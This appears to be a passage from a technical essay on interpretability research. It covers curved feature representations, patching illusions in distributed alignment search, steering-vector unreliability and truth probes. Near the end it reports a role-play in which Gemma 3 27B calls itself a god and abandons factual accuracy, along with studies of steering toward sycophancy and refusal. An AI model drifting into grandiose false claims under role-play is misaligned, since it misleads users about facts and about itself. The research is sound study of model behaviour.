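As the second section explained, a circle can still be linear in Olah's sense, because each point on it defines a ray along which length represents intensity. Tuesday therefore has its own direction. But Olah points out in a note for Anthropic that the circle contains infinitely many such directions, and nothing distinguishes the seven that represent days of the week from the rest.

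Reading the day with a dot product is harder if the intensity varies. At unit intensity, the dot product with the Tuesday direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 then picks out only Tuesday, but a Monday with twice the intensity has a value of 1.25 and also passes.

A third dimension solves this problem. Suppose the model also stores the intensity $\rho$ on an axis of its own, so that a day at angle $\varphi$ has the activation $\rho\,(1, \cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. If Tuesday is at angle $\theta$, the reading vector $(-0.8, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ gives

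$$\rho\,\big(\cos(\varphi - \theta) - 0.8\big)$$

which is positive for Tuesday and negative for every other day, at any intensity. The points now form a cone. That is also the shape Engels and colleagues found. In their data, the first principal component was usually intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B represents the days of the week continuously. They used a version of Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test, with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the representation of the early phrase for each day lay toward the day before, and that of the late phrase lay toward the day after.

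The position of "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday only slightly favors a continuous feature. If Monday and Tuesday were two separate features and the phrase activated both, their sum would also lie between them, on the same ray as the halfway point of the circle and differing from it only in length. A stronger test would check whether later layers treat the point in between as a distinct time or as a mix of both days.

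### Distance along the curve

If a feature is continuous, distances between its values should be meaningful. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness, but two distant values can have similar vectors if they lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) work out what can still be inferred from cosine similarity.

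They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. "Is a Beatle" would have only one value, present whenever the feature is. A hierarchy has separate values whose distances follow a tree, and the time of year has values on a loop. They assume that each value $z$ has its own unit vector $\phi(z)$, that nearby values have nearby vectors, and that for values a short distance $d$ apart, the cosine depends only on the distance:

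$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g(d^2)$$

where $g$ falls as $d$ grows. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. Since $g(0) = 1$, the cosine for a small step is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, and therefore

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$$

Each small change in the feature's value moves the representation a proportional distance in activation space. These steps add up, so the distance along the curve, or manifold, is proportional to the distance between the values. Cosine similarity therefore directly reflects distance only between nearby values, and the cosine between January and June may not indicate how far apart they are.

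To test the theory, Modell and colleagues estimated distances along a curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbors and adding up the lengths of the links. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The evidence for colors, arranged by hue, was weaker.

The years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of how long it was before 2019, the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. This is a plausible way to store years, since people write more about recent ones, but the researchers chose the scale after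 even spacing had failed to fit, and almost any ordered curve could fit given enough freedom to choose a distance.

They also found that the circles of days and months in Mistral weave up and down through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. One reason for a curve to bend is that bending makes more properties linearly readable. If a model stores a year $z$ only along a line, a dot product can detect late years or early ones but not the middle of the century. If it also stores $z^2$, some dot product equals $-(z - 1950)^2$ plus a constant, and this value is highest at 1950.

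### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, uses a bend like this to track line length. Many texts in a model's training data have lines of a fixed width, so the next token is sometimes a line break. To predict it, the model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is.

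The character count doesn't lie along a single line, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten were active over overlapping ranges of the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At a count of 50, both are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely. Together, the ten features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The count can therefore be accurately described both as ten discrete features and as one continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues say that the features were useful for discovering the mechanism, but that splitting it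 into so many pieces imposes a "complexity tax" that the curve partly removes. Modell and colleagues conjecture that much of the feature splitting described in the last section comes from autoencoders covering curves in this way.

The model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions substantially hurt its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

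The clearest geometric step is detecting that a line is nearly full. The model represents the current character count on one curve and the line width on another. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product between them highest when the count is just short of the width. In one of the study's examples, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 and the next word needs 10, so the model should start a new line. A single head's output would not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

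This step would not work with a single direction. If both numbers lay along lines, their dot product would be the count times the width, which keeps rising as either number grows and does not peak where they match. A line would also have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, while a curve can separate them by angle.

But a model can have a curve and still use only one direction of it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5 7B which of two numbers was larger. The activations for numbers formed a curve, yet changing them along a single direction was enough to change the model's answer. The model copied the first number to the position of the second, where the two had nearly perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the activation contained

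$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions of the numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$. Later neurons then compared them.

The two studies are compatible because their tasks have different requirements. A direction is enough for deciding which number is larger, since that requires only a value that rises with the number. Detecting that two numbers nearly match requires a response that peaks when they are close, which a curve provides. Whether a concept is better described as a curve or a direction can therefore depend on the computation that uses it.

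### Onions

All of the shapes so far are compatible with linearity in Olah's sense. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that is not. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and must store the whole sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks encoded each symbol as a direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence as the length along that direction. Csordás and colleagues compare the result to the layers of an onion.

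With two symbols, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and a scale of 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second, there are four possible sequences of length two:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | (1.1, 0) |
| $a$, $b$ | (1, 0.1) |
| $b$, $a$ | (0.1, 1) |
| $b$, $b$ | (0, 1.1) |

The four points lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates between $a$ and $b$ from top to bottom. No linear probe can read the second symbol, because no single cut across the line separates the $a$ points from the $b$ points. The network can read it in steps. It gets the first symbol from the largest coordinate, outputs that symbol and subtracts it, then gets the second symbol from the largest coordinate of the remainder. Olah's scaling property fails here because length represents position, not intensity.

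To see which networks used this code, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace symbols in the stored sequence, assuming a different kind of code each time. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended output, by the number of dimensions in the network's memory.

| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
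| A subspace for each pair of neighbors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the onion edits worked in the smallest networks. The largest networks had room for linear codes and learned them. The onion edits also worked on these networks, probably because the edits could imitate how the networks took in each token, so the bottom row is not evidence that large networks use onion representations.

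The onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found refute the claim that neural networks always represent features linearly, but they have limited bearing on transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could appear in transformers, since language models also have more features than dimensions, but they didn't test any language models. Onions are less necessary in a transformer, because attention can look up an earlier token's own activation instead of extracting it from a sum. An onion also has to be decoded in order, which suits reciting a list but not looking up a single feature, such as whether a person is a Buddhist. In a transformer, an onion would be most likely at a position that has to summarize a sequence.

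### Directions as tangents

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the straight parts of an activation from the curved ones. It starts from the activation manifold, the set of all activations that occur at a layer. The tangent space at each point consists of the directions in which an activation can move slightly and stay in the set.

If a feature is a single direction with variable strength, its vector lies in its own tangent space, because changing its strength means moving along that vector. A point on a circle centered at zero can only move around the circle, at right angles to its own vector, so its vector lies outside its tangent space. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep single-direction features and remove curved ones.

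For example, let the first coordinate be the strength of "Beatle" and the other two a weekday on a circle of radius 1. At the activation $(2, 1, 0)$, a change in strength moves the activation along the first axis, and a small change in the day moves it along the third. Projecting the activation onto these two axes gives $(2, 0, 0)$, the Beatle part, and leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, the day.

Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy a short list of values. The network stored the numbers on two circles and the list along separate directions. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still copy the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the rest, it could still add but copied the list badly.

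The tests on language models used a tool that estimates which words an activation will lead the model to produce, and compared how well it worked on the tangent part, the remainder and the whole activation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tool worked at least as well on the tangent part as on the whole activation in all six sets of tests. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same was true for multilingual text, typos, word associations and poetry. On arithmetic, however, the remainder did better than the whole activation in OLMo, and both parts did worse in Llama. These results suggest that single directions carry most of the information such tools can extract, and that arithmetic relies more on curves.

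However, the method separates straight features from curved ones differently than Engels and colleagues do. It detects whether a feature's strength can vary, which is Olah's scaling property, not whether the feature has one dimension or several. If the intensity of a weekday can vary, the circle of weekdays becomes a cone, and each point on the cone lies in its own tangent space, so the projection would keep the day along with the Beatle. Mackey and colleagues also note that the method is only an approximation and won't always remove every curved feature.

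### Back to names, religions and professions

None of these studies was designed to test religions or professions, so the following is a guess about which of them resemble the weekdays. "Is Paul McCartney" and "is an apostle" look like separate features with no values in between. A text can be ambiguous about whether "Paul" is the apostle or the Beatle without describing someone halfway between them.

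Religion looks similar, but people can be more or less devout, which a model might represent as the length of a vector along one direction. Religions also have branches, which makes them a hierarchy in Modell and colleagues' terms. Someone who was raised Christian and now practices Buddhism seems better described by two features than by a point between the two religions.

Professions are a less clear case. A paramedic's work overlaps with a nurse's and a firefighter's, and jobs vary by degrees in pay, training and time spent outdoors. A model could represent each job with its own direction, place similar jobs near each other on a surface, or do both. The dates of historical figures are the most likely of these attributes to form a curve.

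Counting the dimensions a feature spans could help show whether it is continuous. If 35 professions were all equally far apart, they would span 34 dimensions, while a gently curved surface would span far fewer. But a network with too few dimensions also places related categories close together, so a low count wouldn't prove that the feature is continuous. The mixture index has the same weakness. Modell and colleagues' test needs a distance to compare with, which is easy to choose for dates but hard for religions.

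An intervention would be more decisive. A researcher could fit a surface to the activations for many professions, leaving out paramedics, and move a nurse's activation along it toward a firefighter's. If the model started to describe a paramedic partway, the space between the two jobs would be meaningful to the model. If its answers switched from "nurse" to "firefighter", or mixed the two, the professions would be separate features for that model, even if the surface looked smooth. Researchers could test whether the method can detect a continuous feature by repeating the experiment with dates, leaving out the years around 1900 and moving from 1850 to 1950.

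## Whether the model uses the direction that was found

A linear probe can find the sentiment of a review in a model's activations even if no later layer reads it. The sentiment may correlate with something the model does use, such as the topic, or a layer may pass on more of its input than later layers use. For example, Sakata and colleagues' directions for hierarchies often identified the right parent concept even where editing along them did not change the model's answer.

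An intervention tests more directly whether the model uses the direction. The researcher changes the activation along that direction and nothing else, then checks whether the output changes as it would if the property had changed. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place. Seeing the expected change is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, because the intervention can affect the output through a pathway that ordinary text never activates.

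### Patching along a direction

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, while patching copies a value from one text into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then gives the second activation the first one's value along a unit vector $v$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{Colosseum}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{Eiffel}} - v \cdot a_{\text{Colosseum}})\,v$$

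If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, $v$ affects the answer.

The accuracy of patching depends on the accuracy of the direction. In the six-name example with $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, patching from Peter into Ringo along $A$ changes $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, which is John's activation. Patching along the difference-of-means estimate $A - \tfrac12 B$, scaled to length one, gives $(1.2, 0.4)$. Ringo's apostle value is now too high, and his Beatle value has fallen by more than half.

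Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a direction that has the desired effect when patched:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a property the model might use, such as which of two names comes first.
2. Take a base text and a source text, and work out what the model should output for the base if the property had the source's value.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
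4. Run the rest of the model and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the target. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test $R$ on new ones.

Lee and colleagues write the third step as

$$R^{\top}\big[(I - \Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. When $k = 1$, this is the patching formula above, with the first row of $R$ as $v$. The usual score, interchange accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the target answer. Because training rewards only the output, DAS has no reason to prefer a direction that the model normally uses over one that merely works.

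### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can mislead. A patched direction can combine a disconnected part, which differs between the two texts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value in both texts.

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, with true statements at $(1, 0)$ and false ones at $(-1, 0)$. No later layer uses the first coordinate, but the model would answer "true" if the second rose to 1. The table shows what happens to a false statement after patching from a true one.

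| Direction patched | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, disconnected | $(1, 0)$ | None, because later layers ignore this coordinate |
| $(0, 1)$, dormant | $(-1, 0)$ | None, because both statements have the value 0 |
| $(0.71, 0.71)$, their sum | $(0, 1)$ | The model answers "true" |

The two statements differ by 1.41 along the diagonal, entirely because of the first coordinate. Patching adds this difference along the diagonal, which raises both coordinates by 1 and so activates the dormant second coordinate. The diagonal also separates true from false statements, so it would pass both a probing test and an intervention test. But the model never uses this layer to judge truth, and no real statement produces the activation $(0, 1)$.

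### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. They used the sentences about Mary and John from the section on sparse autoencoders, and the model had to predict the name that wasn't repeated. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute little.

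DAS found one direction for name order among the MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP writes to the residual stream through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Each direction was patched both whole and without the part that the next step ignores. For the residual stream, the ignored part was approximated from the heads that read the signal.

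The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in scores. A 100% reduction would erase the preference on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
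| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction nearly halved the preference, even though replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. A direction calculated without DAS, from the heads that read the signal, had a similar effect of 111.5%.

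In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions should be common. Whenever two parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, the MLPs between them also receive the signal, so the MLPs' neurons vary with it. An MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so some pattern of neuron activity will usually write the same signal back. Both conditions are therefore met whether or not the MLP uses the signal. Makelov, Lange and colleagues could even find a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

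They also tested factual attributes, using 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. Patching along a separate DAS direction for each pair could often change the answer, for example by swapping one landmark's city for another's. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that for each such patch, a small edit to the MLP's weights produces the same output at that token. This may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

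### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. Geiger, who led the work on DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

Their main objection concerns a toy network from the first paper. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues call the third coordinate the faithful direction and the sum of the first two an illusory one. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along either direction changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues show that the faithful direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a component that does not affect the output. When they remove it, the remaining vector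 is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with it raises the output only to 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the supposedly faithful direction fails the test for illusions.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as in the patching formula, brings the output all the way to 5. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because removing the part the network ignores leaves a vector in that same direction. Either way, the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "faithful" and "illusory" are artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the two directions' roles.

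The objection is weaker for GPT-2. Replacing the whole hidden activation in the toy network changes the output completely, but replacing GPT-2's whole MLP activation doesn't weaken the preference at all. This comparison is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't rely on this MLP for name order, and it doesn't require splitting the direction into parts.

Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP contains little of this information, but they interpret a 4.2% flip rate as a failure of DAS to find anything. They point out that a large reduction in preference can be misleading, because a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in the 2023 paper. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it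 flips few answers by itself.

The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may have found only a direction that produces that answer. The conference version says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream, which later layers can't bypass, and testing more than a direction's effect on the output.

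### Why steering vectors are unreliable

A direction can also have the right effect on average but the wrong effect on many individual texts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. They computed each direction from 250 pairs of answers, subtracting the mean activation at layer 13 for answers that did not show the behavior from the mean for those that did. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

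*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis released as a paper in February 2026, measures how much steering raises the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer. On the six most steerable datasets, the average increase was 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vector. That multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 8 to 23. But steering lowered the relative score on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions in these datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, it lowered the score on about half the questions, and some vectors lowered it on average.

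Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would be steerable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of answers. The other is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{difference between the group means}|}{\sqrt{\text{average of the two variances}}}$$

Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

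The more the pairs' difference vectors vary in direction, the more they cancel when averaged, and the shorter the steering vector is relative to them. The difference vectors were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the difference vectors within a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference vector was about 60° from the steering vector.

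Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven ways of collecting the activations, such as adding instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet none of the seven methods was clearly best, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. This makes it hard to call any one of these vectors *the* direction for a behavior. The vectors differed partly because some prompts included the answer and others stopped just before it.

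Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The results fit this conclusion, but they are correlations from one model. Inconsistent questions could also make the pairs disagree, even if the model had a single direction for the behavior.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Directional agreement was close behind, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. The signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74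 after they controlled for differences between datasets or, separately, between layers.

### Steering with correlated concepts

To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from known feature directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, and almost none with how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests that a high ratio indicates an accurate steering vector.

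However, only the target feature's distribution differed between the two artificial groups. The other features added noise but did not correlate with the target. In the six names, "Beatle" does correlate with "apostle", so the estimated apostles direction is $A - \tfrac12 B$, and adding it to Ringo halves his Beatle value. Including two names from outside both groups corrects the direction to $A$ but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 to 2, so the less accurate vector gets the better score.

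Leaving out John and Paul makes the problem worse. Every apostle is then at $A$ and every Beatle at $B$, so each difference between an apostle and a Beatle is exactly $A - B$. These differences agree perfectly in direction, and the groups separate completely. But adding this vector to Ringo turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, which makes him an apostle and removes him from the Beatles. A test that asked the model only about apostles would count this as a success.

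These measures can indicate that a dataset doesn't define a consistent direction, but they can't show that a consistent direction represents only one concept. To test that, the researcher also has to measure the other concept before and after steering.

### The same direction later in a conversation

The second section described a truth probe that reversed during a conversation about AI consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues also found a reversal when they replayed a role-play about chakras, in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's scores reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for basic science. The model's answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

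The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two AIs in a scripted dialogue argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores barely changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, although the story was full of false claims. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version, so a direction that looks stable in a small model may not be stable in a larger one.

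Choosing a different layer would not have helped. Truth probes became reliable about a third of the way through the model, and the reversals appeared from there on. An ethics probe trained without opposite-day examples also reversed on "opposite day".

In some conversations, the same steering intervention also had opposite effects at different points, so a steering vector tested on short prompts may behave differently in long conversations. This result doesn't show that the model uses the directions the probes found, because Lampinen and colleagues read those directions from the token of an answer already given but steered at earlier positions, where the representations may play a different role. They also tested only a small number of conversations.

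### Middle layers and the last layer

The main theoretical arguments for linear representations start from the dot products that score each possible next token. Training on those scores encourages linear structure in the last layer's activations, but the arguments don't extend to earlier layers. Experiments, however, usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and get worse toward the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, in a 28-layer model, and both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Most of the non-linear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, come from the last layer, where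 the theory gives the least reason to expect them.

Skean and colleagues (2025) offer reasons why middle layers often give better representations in general, but Lee and colleagues still consider the question about linearity open. The last layer may keep mainly the information needed to choose the next token. For example, the sentiment of a review may matter little when the next word is "the".

The name-order signal in GPT-2 suggests another reason why steering works best before the final layers. Wu and colleagues ran DAS at several points around layer 8. Interchange accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the residual stream after the layer. The heads that use the signal are in layers 9 to 11, so changing it after they have read it should have little effect. If sentiment and truth work similarly, steering can succeed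 only between the layers that write a feature and the layers that read it. Probes don't have this limit, because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. This would therefore not explain why sentiment probes also get worse toward the final layers.
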